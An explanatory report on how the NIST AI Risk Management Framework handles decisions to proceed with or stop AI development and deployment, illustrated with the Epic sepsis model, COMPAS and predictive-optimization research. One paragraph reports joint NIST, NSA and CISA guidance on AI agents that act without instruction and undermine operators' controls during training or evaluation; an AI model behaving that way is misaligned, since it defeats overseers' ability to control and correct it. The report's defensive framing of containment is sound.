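# Deciding whether AI development or deployment should proceed under the NIST AI Risk Management Framework

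## What the NIST framework says about proceeding and stopping

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to handling the risks of AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the US Department of Commerce, released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023. Much of the text covers how to find, measure and reduce risks in systems that an organization has already decided to build or use. Fewer passages cover whether to start building or using a system, whether to continue, and when to stop.

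NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is for organizations of any size and in any sector that design, develop, deploy or use AI. The framework is voluntary, and NIST is not a regulator. Congress called for the framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and NIST wrote it with substantial outside help, including three public workshops and comments on two drafts.

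The document has two parts. Part 1 sets out concepts. Part 2 contains what NIST calls the Core, which sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers an organization's standing arrangements: its policies, its training, its inventory of AI systems, and who answers for what. These apply to all of its systems at once and need upkeep for as long as it uses AI.
- **Map** is the study of one system in its setting. The organization writes down the system's purpose, the people who will use it or feel its effects, the laws that apply, and the likelihood and size of each expected impact.
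- **Measure** is testing and monitoring. It happens before deployment and regularly afterwards, with the help of assessors who did not build the system.
- **Manage** is acting on the results. The organization ranks the risks, chooses a response to each, and prepares for incidents.

NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, such as MANAGE 1.1. Each subcategory describes an outcome that an organization should achieve but leaves the method open. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the subcategories are not a checklist and that organizations may select from them. NIST therefore allows a company to adopt the AI RMF without MANAGE 1.1, the outcome that calls for a decision on whether to proceed. The Playbook, an online companion that suggests actions for each outcome, is also voluntary.

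### Risk, tolerance and evidence

The AI RMF defines risk as a combination of the likelihood of an event and the magnitude of its consequences. Consequences can be good or bad, so NIST uses "negative risk" to mean possible harm. This includes harm to individuals, communities, organizations, society and the environment. NIST gives no formula for combining likelihood and magnitude, but a common choice is to multiply them. By that method, a 10 percent chance of losing $1,000 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $10 million both have an expected loss of $100. Many organizations would not treat those two risks alike, and NIST's definition does not require them to.

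Risk tolerance is an organization's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST does not set a level. It says organizations should follow any limits already set by laws, regulators or sector guidelines, and define a "reasonable" tolerance of their own where there are none. The organization that wants to launch a system may therefore also decide how much risk is acceptable, even though the harm may fall on people who had no say in that decision. NIST concedes that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where the difficulties of specifying a tolerance remain unresolved.

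The NIST framework defines residual risk in two ways that do not quite match. Section 1.2.3 follows ISO Guide 73, a risk-management vocabulary from the International Organization for Standardization, and defines it as the risk that remains after treatment. MANAGE 1.4 defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose a developer cuts the chance of a harmful error from 4 percent to 1 percent. Under the ISO definition, the remaining 1 percent is residual risk. Under MANAGE 1.4, the developer could argue that it has mitigated this risk and need not count it. The ISO definition fits the framework as a whole better, because MEASURE 2.6 calls for comparing residual risk with tolerance, and that comparison would be worth little if it left out partly treated risks.

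The evidence for that comparison comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In ordinary engineering usage, verification checks a system against its specification. Validation, in the ISO definition that NIST adopts, confirms with objective evidence that the system meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A system can pass verification and fail validation if its specification doesn't fit the intended use. Because methods differ so much between applications, NIST has drafted separate guidance on designing these assessments, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and took comments on it until October 6, 2026.

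Organizations may have to decide whether to proceed without good evidence about a system's risks, because laboratory results can differ from what happens in use and some risks have no reliable metric. NIST warns that being unable to measure a risk does not show that the system's risk is high or low. Under MEASURE 1.1, organizations document the risks that they cannot or will not measure. The framework lets them decide whether to proceed with those risks unmeasured.

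### The passages in the order an organization meets them

The passages on proceeding and stopping are spread across both parts of the document. The table lists them in the order they first matter. This order is a reconstruction, since NIST lets users perform the functions in any order, though it expects most users to start with Map once Govern is in place.

| When | Reference | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
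| Before any project | GOVERN 2.3 | Executive leaders take responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI. |
| Before any project | MAP 1.5 | The organization determines its risk tolerances and writes them down. |
| First idea | Section 3 | Everyone involved shares the duty to determine whether AI is an appropriate or necessary tool for the purpose. |
| First idea, and again when planning how to treat risks | MANAGE 2.1 | The organization considers what managing the risks will take, along with workable alternatives that use no AI. |
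| End of Map | Section 5.2 | The organization knows enough about context and impacts to make an initial go/no-go decision on designing, developing or deploying the system. |
| Before deployment, then regularly | MEASURE 2.6 | Evaluators show that the system is safe, that its residual negative risk stays within tolerance, and that it can fail safely. |
| After measurement | Section 5.3 | Where desirable characteristics conflict, the options include removing the system from design, development, production or use. |
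| After measurement | MANAGE 1.1 | The organization determines whether the system achieves its purposes and whether development or deployment should proceed. |
| After measurement | MANAGE 1.3 | For each high-priority risk the organization plans a response, such as mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting it. |
| In operation | MANAGE 2.3 | Staff follow set procedures to respond to, and recover from, a risk that nobody knew about before. |
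| In operation | MANAGE 2.4 | Mechanisms exist, and named people have the job, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. |
| At any stage | Section 1.2.3 | While negative risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should cease safely, until the organization can manage the risk. |
| Retirement | GOVERN 1.7 | The organization has procedures for phasing systems out without adding risk or damaging its own trustworthiness. |

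Suppose a hospital pharmacy wants a model to flag dangerous drug combinations. Before anyone proposes the model, the hospital should have an executive who is accountable for such decisions and a written tolerance for missed warnings. The pharmacists then ask whether the job needs AI at all, since a fixed list of known interactions might be enough. During mapping, they identify who will read the warnings, which patients are most exposed and how much harm a missed warning could do. The hospital uses this information to make what NIST calls an "initial" go/no-go decision. The word "initial" is important because the hospital may not have any test results yet.

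If the hospital goes ahead, testers measure how often the model misses a dangerous pair and check whether it fails safely when given a drug absent from its training data. Management then uses the results to decide again whether to proceed. After launch, a newly approved drug may expose an error that no test covered, so the staff will need a way to remove the model from the prescribing process and a person on duty with the authority to do it. By the time the hospital retires the model years later, the pharmacists may have stopped checking combinations themselves. Under GOVERN 1.7, an organization should prepare for this sort of problem in advance.

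NIST's numbering obscures some of this. Non-AI alternatives appear under Manage, the last of the four functions, although comparing them with an AI system is most useful before anyone has built anything. (The introduction to Map does mention an early decision about "the need for an AI solution".) The position of the cessation sentence causes a worse problem. It is in section 1.2.3, in Part 1, and no subcategory in the Core repeats it. The closest equivalents in the Core are removal in section 5.3 and "avoiding" in MANAGE 1.3, but each is only one option among several, whereas section 1.2.3 uses "should". A compliance team that copies the Core's tables into a spreadsheet will get rows for deciding whether to proceed and for switching a system off, but no row for the rule that work should cease while the risk is unacceptable.

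### Three separate questions

An organization that follows all these passages has to answer three questions: whether the system works, whether it is worth its risks, and whether those risks are too great for anyone to take. MANAGE 1.1 puts the first two in one sentence, but they need separate answers because a system can achieve its purpose and still not be worth its risks.

Suppose the hospital wanted a model that catches 90 of every 100 dangerous combinations, and testers find that it catches 95. The model meets the target, but if the fixed list already catches 94, the hospital would be taking on unfamiliar kinds of failure, and the cost of monitoring for them, to catch one more combination in every 100. Test scores alone are not enough to decide whether that is worthwhile. NIST ties the decision to commission or deploy a system to its "relative risks, impacts, costs, and benefits", which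 means weighing them with input from a broad range of interested parties.

Suppose the model performs much better than the list overall, but a fault suppresses its warnings for children, and some of them are seriously harmed. The model might still make fewer total errors than the list. Under section 1.2.3, the hospital should stop using it anyway, because severe harm is actually occurring and NIST's sentence makes no exception for benefits that might offset the harm. The stop lasts until the hospital can manage the fault sufficiently.

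MEASURE 2.6 separates weighing from stopping less clearly, because its limit is the organization's own risk tolerance. NIST defines risk tolerance by reference to objectives, so a hospital that expects large benefits from its model can decide to tolerate more risk. The limit then moves with the expected benefit, and whether a system may run at all comes to depend on whether running it seems worthwhile. An organization that wants a fixed limit has to write it down before it knows how much it will want to launch.

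### The revision

The 2023 text is still current, but NIST is revising it. According to a notice above the web version of NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House's AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025 gave the agency several tasks, including removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. The notice was still up in late August 2026. NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, also confirms that a revision is under way. NIST appears not to have published a draft by December 2026.

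An executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The order's wording, given in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, does not require changes to historical documents, so the AI RMF can keep its name for now. A revised edition may well say "SI", as NIST (2026) already does in a November draft on attacks against machine-learning systems.

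None of the passages in the table mentions misinformation, diversity or climate, so an edit limited to the Action Plan's list would not change them. Such an edit is more likely to affect GOVERN 3.1, on having a diverse team inform decisions throughout a system's life, MAP 1.2, on demographic diversity among the people who establish its context, and MEASURE 2.12, on the environmental impact of training models. Cuts to these provisions could change who takes part in a decision to proceed and which harms they look for, even if the text about the decision itself stayed the same. Under NIST's numbering rule, a minor revision would be version 1.1. A fuller review, with formal input from the AI community, is due no later than 2028.

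Businesses that already use the framework have asked the government to revise it cautiously. On February 13, 2026, the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations wrote to Commerce Department officials, who were preparing what the associations called "targeted modifications". They asked the department to preserve the framework's "core structure and functions", as reported in ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). They argued that the framework gives everyone a common language, that its voluntary approach suits different jurisdictions, and that companies have invested heavily in putting it to use. A revision on those terms would probably keep MANAGE 1.1 and MANAGE 2.4. It is less clear whether the request covers Part 1, which contains the cessation sentence.

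NIST has issued new guidance on stopping ahead of the revision. According to ExecutiveGov, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly published ten voluntary practices in October 2026 for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls during training or evaluation. The recommended steps include shutting down the unwanted behavior and confirming containment before the agents resume work.

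## Whether a system achieves its intended purpose

Under MANAGE 1.1, an organization determines whether an AI system "achieves its intended purposes and stated objectives". It can only do this if it has already written down what the system is for, which it does under MAP 1.1. That record covers the system's purposes, its expected users, the settings in which they will use it, the laws and norms that apply there, and the assumptions behind all of this. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* provides this list but no formal definition of "intended purpose".

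The wording of a purpose affects whether anyone can test it. "Flag dangerous drug combinations" only names a task, but "warn pharmacists at this hospital about dangerous combinations before they dispense a prescription, for patients of all ages" is specific enough for testers to find that the system falls short. A stated objective can also set a level of performance, such as catching 90 of every 100 dangerous combinations.

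### Validity and reliability

NIST takes its definition of validation from the ISO 9000 standard. The definition refers to a specific intended use, so a system can only be valid for a particular use. A model that is valid for warning hospital pharmacists may not be valid for warning patients at home, who can't tell a serious alert from a trivial one.

Reliability, in another ISO definition, is the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". This is stricter than the everyday meaning, since a clock that always runs ten minutes fast is consistent but does not perform as required. The definition also requires performance to last for a given period. A drug-warning model could pass validation in March and be unreliable by June because it crashes whenever the hospital updates its drug database.

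NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) treats validity and reliability as a necessary condition of trustworthiness and the basis for its other characteristics, such as safety and fairness. Under MEASURE 2.5, organizations should therefore demonstrate both before deployment and document how far the results apply outside the conditions in which the system was developed.

### What a test score can miss

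Testers can rarely observe directly whether a system achieves its purpose, so they measure a proxy. The hospital wants fewer patients harmed by their prescriptions, but its testers measure the share of dangerous pairs that the model flags. If the model flags 95 of 100 dangerous pairs and pharmacists dismiss half the warnings without reading them, the score is still 95 percent. MAP 2.3 mentions "construct validation", which means checking that a measurement captures the concept it stands for. In the Playbook, NIST's *Manage* suggests that organizations document how well their metrics match the system's goals. NIST's *Measure* suggests that they define acceptable limits for performance, including for how errors are distributed.

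Even a good metric can give a different result once the system is in use. MEASURE 2.3 calls for tests under conditions similar to those of deployment because, according to the Playbook, current AI systems are "brittle" and do not transfer well outside the environment they were trained in. NIST concludes that organizations will have to rely on local evaluations and continuous monitoring. A vendor cannot do all of this for its customers, because developers often don't know how a customer will use the system.

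### The Epic sepsis model

Both problems arose with a hospital alarm for sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs. Prompt treatment with fluids and antibiotics reduces deaths. Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, offered a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis and alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold. Hundreds of US hospitals had already implemented it when Wong, Otles and colleagues checked it against records from the University of Michigan's health system in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021).

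The records covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalizations, about 7 percent. NHLBI, the US government's heart, lung and blood institute, reports that the model missed 1,709 of these cases even though it sent alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalizations. It therefore caught 843 cases, a sensitivity (the share of true cases the model flags) of 33 percent.

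These figures are enough to work out the positive predictive value, which is the share of alerts that are correct:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence ÷ alert rate = 0.33 × 0.07 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.13

Of every 100 hospitalizations, about 7 involve sepsis, and the model catches a third of those, or 2.3. It sends 18 alerts in total, so about 13 percent of them are for sepsis cases. The study's figure is 12 percent, and the difference comes from rounding. The table reconstructs the counts, and those that depend on the rounded alert rate are approximate.

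| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | about 6,080 | about 6,920 |
| No alert | 1,709 | about 29,820 | about 31,530 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts to find one case of sepsis. The absence of an alert gave them little information, since about 95 percent of patients without an alert did not have sepsis, compared with 93 percent of all patients. The model still did better than chance. Alerts on a random 18 percent of hospitalizations would have caught 18 percent of the cases, and under 7 percent of those alerts would have been correct.

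A reviewer who had seen only the vendor's figures would have expected Epic's sepsis model to perform much better than it did at Michigan Medicine. Epic's documentation gave an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. The Michigan team measured 0.63. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Part of the difference may come from different definitions of sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful. NHLBI describes the developer's definition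 as based on treatment and care. Such a definition may count patients only once staff have begun to treat them, so a model could score well by finding cases the staff already know about.

A go/no-go reviewer's conclusion should have depended on the purpose the hospital had written down. If the model was meant to catch most sepsis early, it failed, since it missed two cases in three. If it was meant to draw attention to patients whom staff would otherwise overlook, the reviewer would need to know how many of the 843 the staff had not yet recognized, which sensitivity does not measure. In either case, the evidence did not support hospital-wide alerts at that threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more cases but caused more false alarms, and an AUC of 0.63 makes it unlikely that any threshold would have balanced the two well. A sensible decision would have been to keep the alerts off,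 score patients in the background, and compare the model's warnings with what clinicians already knew.

That decision would not necessarily hold for other hospitals. The study used past records from one health system, and Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that other evaluations of the same model found AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how common sepsis is. On a ward where 30 percent of patients had sepsis, about 45 percent of alerts would be correct, given the same sensitivity and the same rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis.

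The Michigan results apply to the first version of Epic's model, and Epic has since developed a second. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 inpatient encounters at four US health systems and reports AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. This is a large improvement in ranking patients by risk, but performance still varied a lot between institutions, few of the alerts were correct, and the number of alerts remained a burden. The study recommends that each hospital validate the model locally and find ways to silence alerts. A reviewer today would have a stronger case for going ahead, but would still need the hospital's own figures.

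### The assumption that systems work

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that cases like this are a general problem. They say that many deployed AI systems do not work, yet researchers, journalists and policymakers tend to assume that they do. People then debate whether a system is fair, transparent or open to misuse without first asking whether it provides any benefit. Even critics can end up repeating a vendor's claims when they warn that a tool is dangerously powerful, because they assume it works as advertised.

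AI failures can be sorted into four groups. Some systems attempt an impossible task, such as reading criminal intent from a face. Others have design or engineering faults, break down after deployment in conditions nobody tested, or come with false or exaggerated claims about what they can do. Older laws, such as those on consumer protection and product liability, can also apply to these failures without requiring agreement on what ethical AI is.

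Their evidence consists of case studies, so it shows how AI systems fail but not how often. The argument can also be taken too far, because whether a system works is usually a matter of degree. The first Epic model beat chance but fell well short of what a hospital would want. The argument is strongest as a rule that someone should have to show a system works before anyone weighs its benefits, because a benefit that doesn't exist cannot offset a risk.

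The AI RMF warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings, and MANAGE 1.1 names the system's purpose before it mentions proceeding. The Playbook is weaker on this point because none of its five suggested actions for MANAGE 1.1 tells the organization to check the system against its stated purpose. They mostly concern trade-offs between risks and benefits. The nearest equivalent is under Measure, where NIST suggests tests of whether a system is "fit for purpose and functioning as claimed". An organization that prepares for its decision using only the Playbook's page on Manage could miss that suggestion.

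### Why a working system may still have to stop

A system may or may not work, and its risk may or may not be acceptable, which gives four combinations.

| Does it work? | Is the risk acceptable? | Example | Reasonable decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A spam filter diverts most junk mail to a folder where the owner can look for mistakes. | Proceed, if no simpler method does as well. |
| Yes | No | An app correctly identifies strangers from a photo and shows anyone their home addresses. | Stop. |
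| No | Yes | A library's model of demand for books predicts no better than last year's loans. | Do not deploy; more development may be worthwhile. |
| No | No | A triage model sends people with heart attacks home from the emergency room. | Stop. |

The photo app shows that achieving the intended purpose isn't enough to justify proceeding. It does exactly what its developer intended, and a more accurate version would be more dangerous. The library's model shows why a system must still achieve its purpose before it is deployed, even if failure would hurt nobody, because the library would be paying for predictions it already has. Few systems work at the start of development, so continuing it instead requires a reasonable prospect that the system will work and an acceptable level of risk in the meantime.

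NIST says that deploying inaccurate or unreliable systems creates and increases negative risks. How much risk they add depends on what people do with the output. The first Epic model's missed sepsis cases would have done little extra harm if nurses had kept watching for sepsis as closely as before, though its false alarms would still have taken up their time. But the missed cases could have delayed treatment if nurses had watched less closely because no alert had come.

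### Models with no single purpose

It is harder to judge whether a general-purpose language model achieves its intended purpose, because one customer may use it to summarize contracts and another to answer questions about medicines. The developer could state the purpose broadly, as "assisting users with a wide range of tasks", but almost any model achieves that. Or it could leave each customer to judge whether the model works for their own use. This fits the ISO definition of validation, which requires a specific use, but the developer still has to decide, before most of those uses exist, whether to release the model.

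A middle course is to apply MAP 3.3, under which organizations specify and document the scope of application. The developer could list the uses it supports and the uses it excludes, and test a sample of the supported ones. Each customer would then make the determination for its own use. This leaves a gap when people use the model for something on neither list. The AI RMF's definition of robustness extends to uses that nobody initially anticipated, but no developer can test all of them.

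Developers often rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. An average across benchmarks can hide the result that matters to a particular customer. A model that scores 97 percent on nine tasks and 27 percent on a tenth averages 90 percent, which is no help to a customer who needs the tenth. In AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, NIST acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The agency has also tried field testing. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which NIST assessed AI applications by annotating dialogues and giving testers questionnaires.

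NIST's August 2026 draft on evaluation, AI 200-2, takes the organization's own objectives as the starting point. The TEVV-Athlon framework that it proposes is for language models and AI agents as well as older statistical models. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the names of its four stages. Applied to a law firm that wants a language model to review contracts, they might run as follows:

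1. **Articulate and organize.** The firm states its objective: its lawyers should find every termination clause in less time than they now need.
2. **Define and construct.** It chooses what to measure, such as missed clauses, hours spent and whether lawyers notice the model's errors, and designs tests that will produce those data.
3. **Apply and measure.** It runs the tests, perhaps first on old contracts for which it knows the answers and then with lawyers at work.
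4. **Synthesize and interrogate.** It interprets the results and asks what they do and do not support.

The NIST draft calls the tests "Events", which together with "Tools" produce data on "Blocks" that relate to the concepts the organization wants to measure. The draft does not set a standard list of tests that every system must pass. Marks, a risk and compliance consultant, thinks this flexibility is a strength. He highlights the draft's discussion of Goodhart's Law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once people treat it as a target. A firm that picks its model by benchmark score may get one that does well on benchmarks but not necessarily at its intended purpose. Before relying on an evaluation, he would ask what the organization was trying to learn, why it chose those measurements, what assumptions or limitations affected the results, and what it did not test.

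The method takes a general-purpose model's purpose from each organization that uses it. It doesn't resolve the developer's problem at release, and tailor-made evaluations are harder to compare than benchmark scores. The organization also chooses the objectives, so if the law firm's only objective is speed, its evaluation may be favorable even though the model misses clauses that clients need to know about.

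## Non-AI alternatives and the option not to build

A model that finds every termination clause is still a poor purchase for a law firm if a keyword search finds them too. MANAGE 2.1 treats this comparison as a way to reduce risk. It has organizations consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" to reduce the magnitude or likelihood of impacts. A team whose model looks harmless could therefore decide that it has no risk to reduce and skip the comparison, even if the model is no better than the method it replaces.

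The guidance on Map is broader. In the Playbook's notes on MAP 1.1, NIST tells organizations to discuss alternatives that use no AI, or no technology at all, and gives "mostly-manual methods" of collecting and evaluating information as an example. It connects this to whether the setting is narrow enough for the organization to manage an AI system there. The Playbook's suggested actions include these:

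- **MAP 1.1:** Define the system's minimum functionality and benefits, and identify whether an alternative would lead to more trustworthy outcomes.
- **MAP 3.1:** Consider the system's performance against a human baseline or another standard benchmark.
- **MAP 3.2:** Regularly evaluate what failures cost, to inform go/no-go decisions.
- **MANAGE 2.1:** Give risk teams the resources to consider manual, semi-automated or procedural methods, and to catalog past designs that failed.

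In *Framing the Risk Management Framework*, an analysis for the advocacy group EPIC, Fergusson (2023) interprets the Map guidance as recommending a non-AI solution when it is more trustworthy. NIST's own wording is weaker. An organization can "consider" a manual method, find it better and build the model anyway, and it will still have done what the Playbook suggests.

### Three ways to avoid building the full system

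NIST does not define "viable". A reasonable test is whether the alternative provides the minimum functionality the organization wrote down, whether the organization can run it lawfully with staff and money it can get, and whether it would be ready in time. An alternative can pass this test and still perform worse than the AI system. The team should weigh that difference when it compares the two, and it skips this comparison if it calls an alternative unviable for scoring slightly lower.

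Suppose a university wants a model that predicts which students will drop out, so that advisers can offer them help. It has at least three other choices:

- **Not building.** The university spends the money on more advisers, or on emergency grants for which any student can apply.
- **Building something simpler.** An adviser calls every student who has missed two weeks of classes or failed a midterm.
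- **Automating part of the task.** Software puts attendance and grades on one screen, and an adviser decides whom to call.

If the university builds nothing and spends nothing, its present arrangements continue, along with their faults. The simple rule is still a form of prediction and can still pick the wrong students, but a student can find out why the adviser called. With partial automation, a person makes the decision, but this means little if the adviser has 600 students and no time to check anything beyond what the system shows.

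### The case for not building

An early version of the argument comes from human-computer interaction research. In 2011, Baumer and Silberman's *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)* proposed three questions to ask before building, each corresponding to a premise in the case against building.

One premise is that people often have an equally good method that needs little or no technology. For example, gardeners could use temperature sensors to map the warm and cool parts of a garden and choose where to plant tomatoes. Gardeners have made such choices without sensors for hundreds of years, and a neighbor can advise on the local soil and rainfall for free. The sensors would also need maintenance and, eventually, disposal. Even if they raised the yield, the extra vegetables would have to be worth that effort.

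A second premise is that a system can do more harm than the situation it is meant to improve. Researchers who designed a handheld device for taking notes in church found that worshippers feared it would disturb their "inner stillness". The designers had studied how people already took notes, so the problem was the idea of using a computer during a service.

The third premise is that designers may replace a problem with a version that a computer can solve. Foresters in the 18th century calculated the maximum sustainable yield of timber from models that left out birds, fungi and rotting deadwood. This led to poor soil, disease and failed crops, which a better calculation from the same models would not have prevented.

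These premises support asking the questions, but they don't show that the answer is usually no. Baumer and Silberman say so themselves under the heading "Don't Stop Building". Their examples are also mostly minor consumer products and design proposals, where little is lost by not building.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) makes a stronger claim about a narrower class of systems. It argues that seven flaws recur across predictive optimization systems and that better engineering cannot remove them. In these systems, machine learning predicts a future outcome for an individual, and someone then makes a decision about that individual based on the prediction. The university's dropout model qualifies. A traffic prediction model does not, because it isn't used to make decisions about individuals, and neither does an essay grader trained on teachers' past marks,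 because it doesn't predict a future event.

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. | A student may be likely to leave because of a planned move to another city, which tutoring will not prevent. |
| The model predicts a proxy for what people care about. | Optum's ImpactPro predicts healthcare costs as a stand-in for healthcare needs. |
| The training data differ from the place of use. | Some courts use a risk tool in areas where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data, so they detain too many people. |
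| Social outcomes are hard to predict. | Some crimes happen on the spur of the moment. |
| Performance differs between groups. | If two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score cannot give both the same rate of false positives. |
| People cannot effectively contest decisions. | A glitch in a child-welfare tool produced wrong risk scores, and the families under investigation did not know. |
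| People change their behavior to suit the model. | Defendants can guess the best answer when a questionnaire asks whether a hungry person has a right to steal. |

To test this, they reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. These included the top 100 *New York Times* search results for "algorithm", papers from a large machine-learning conference, and competitions on Kaggle, a data-science website. They found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization and chose eight that had serious consequences, were widespread and still in use, and had enough documentation to study. They checked each of the eight systems for all seven flaws and found concrete or partial evidence in all 56 cases.

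That result is less conclusive than it sounds. Wang and colleagues drew up the list of flaws partly from past controversies, and two of the eight systems, the COMPAS risk tool used in US courts and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for child welfare, were already among the most criticized algorithms in the country. For Velogica, a life-insurance tool, all seven findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute such gaps in evidence to developers' secrecy and a lack of research, but missing information is not evidence of a flaw. They also do not score judges, caseworkers or written rules for the same seven flaws.

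"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization should be presumed illegitimate until its developer answers 27 questions about the flaws, and that a developer without satisfactory answers should not proceed. Because this conclusion is about the burden of proof, it can hold even if some of the evidence is weak. (The abstract of the 2024 journal version, by Wang and colleagues, says instead that such systems "fail on [their] own terms".) The developer needs a stronger justification when the consequences are severe, when people cannot go elsewhere, or when the system imposes a burden such as detention. An agency that predicts who might want a vacation and sends them advertisements needs much less justification.

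The proposed LYFT score is an example of a decision not to proceed. It would have allocated donor kidneys by predicting how many years patients would live after a transplant. The proposal was dropped partly because patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant, which would have given people with kidney disease a reason to neglect their health. Another reason was its AUC of only 0.68, not far above the 0.63 of Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan Medicine.

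Wang and colleagues also suggest replacements. When the United States had too few COVID-19 vaccines, it gave them first to broad groups such as health workers and older people, instead of ranking individuals by predicted risk of death. The categories were crude, but people could debate them and estimate when their turn would come. For college places or research grants, an institution could hold a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard. It could also reduce the scarcity that makes ranking people necessary, though this takes money and political support.

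In *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, a one-page outline for a conference discussion, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020) point out that an engineer or student who objects to a project usually has no say, because someone more senior makes the decision. They ask what would help such people defend a refusal to their superiors, and whether refusing should mean ending the project permanently or pausing it until there are rules. They offer no criteria of their own. NIST lists the outline among the Playbook's references for MANAGE 1.1, but none of the actions it suggests there covers how an organization should handle an employee's objection to building.

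### Two tests of simpler methods

Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, used records of defendants from Broward County, Florida, to compare how well COMPAS and simpler methods predicted who would be arrested again within two years. A logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, was right 66.8 percent of the time using only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions, compared with 65.4 percent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also recruited 400 people online to make the same prediction from short descriptions of 1,000 defendants, with each person judging 50. The majority answer for each defendant was right in 67.0 percent of cases, compared with 65.2 percent for COMPAS on the same defendants.

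Wang and colleagues describe a two-feature model as matching COMPAS, a tool with access to 137 features. The developer of COMPAS disputes that contrast, saying that the risk score uses six inputs and the rest are used to assess defendants' needs. The difference between two and six is less striking, but a court paying for COMPAS would still want to know why a simple formula does as well.

The finding about people has held up less well than the finding about the formula. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result, but on three other datasets algorithms predicted more accurately than people. The gap was especially large when participants did not learn after each guess whether they had been right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback. A court that rejected COMPAS in favor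 of unaided judgment could therefore make worse predictions than one that adopted the two-factor formula.

The Fragile Families Challenge tested many more methods. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, gave 160 teams data from a study that had followed thousands of US families since a child's birth. The teams had nearly 13,000 variables per family, covering the years up to age 9, and had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, material hardship and eviction. The organizers scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen:

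R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the model) ÷ (sum of squared errors from always guessing the training average)

A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than predicting the same value for every family. The best entries reached only about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark model that used four variables, three describing the mother and one from the age-9 data, did almost as well.

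The Challenge used survey data on a few thousand families, so larger or more detailed records might allow better predictions. But Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families and concluded, in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, that researchers should expect many life outcomes to be unpredictable even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

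Both tests are better evidence for building something simpler than for building nothing. The two-factor formula is still wrong for about a third of defendants, and it predicts arrests, which are an imperfect measure of crime. If such predictions are too inaccurate to justify jailing someone, the formula is unsuitable too.

### Harm from the existing process

The most serious objection to not building is that the existing process also harms people. Judges, doctors and drivers make mistakes, and an organization that turns down a better system allows those mistakes to continue. The people harmed are easy to overlook because no new system was introduced. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgment is noisy, costly and biased, and that a flawed predictive system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would fail to fix its flaws or cause other serious harm.

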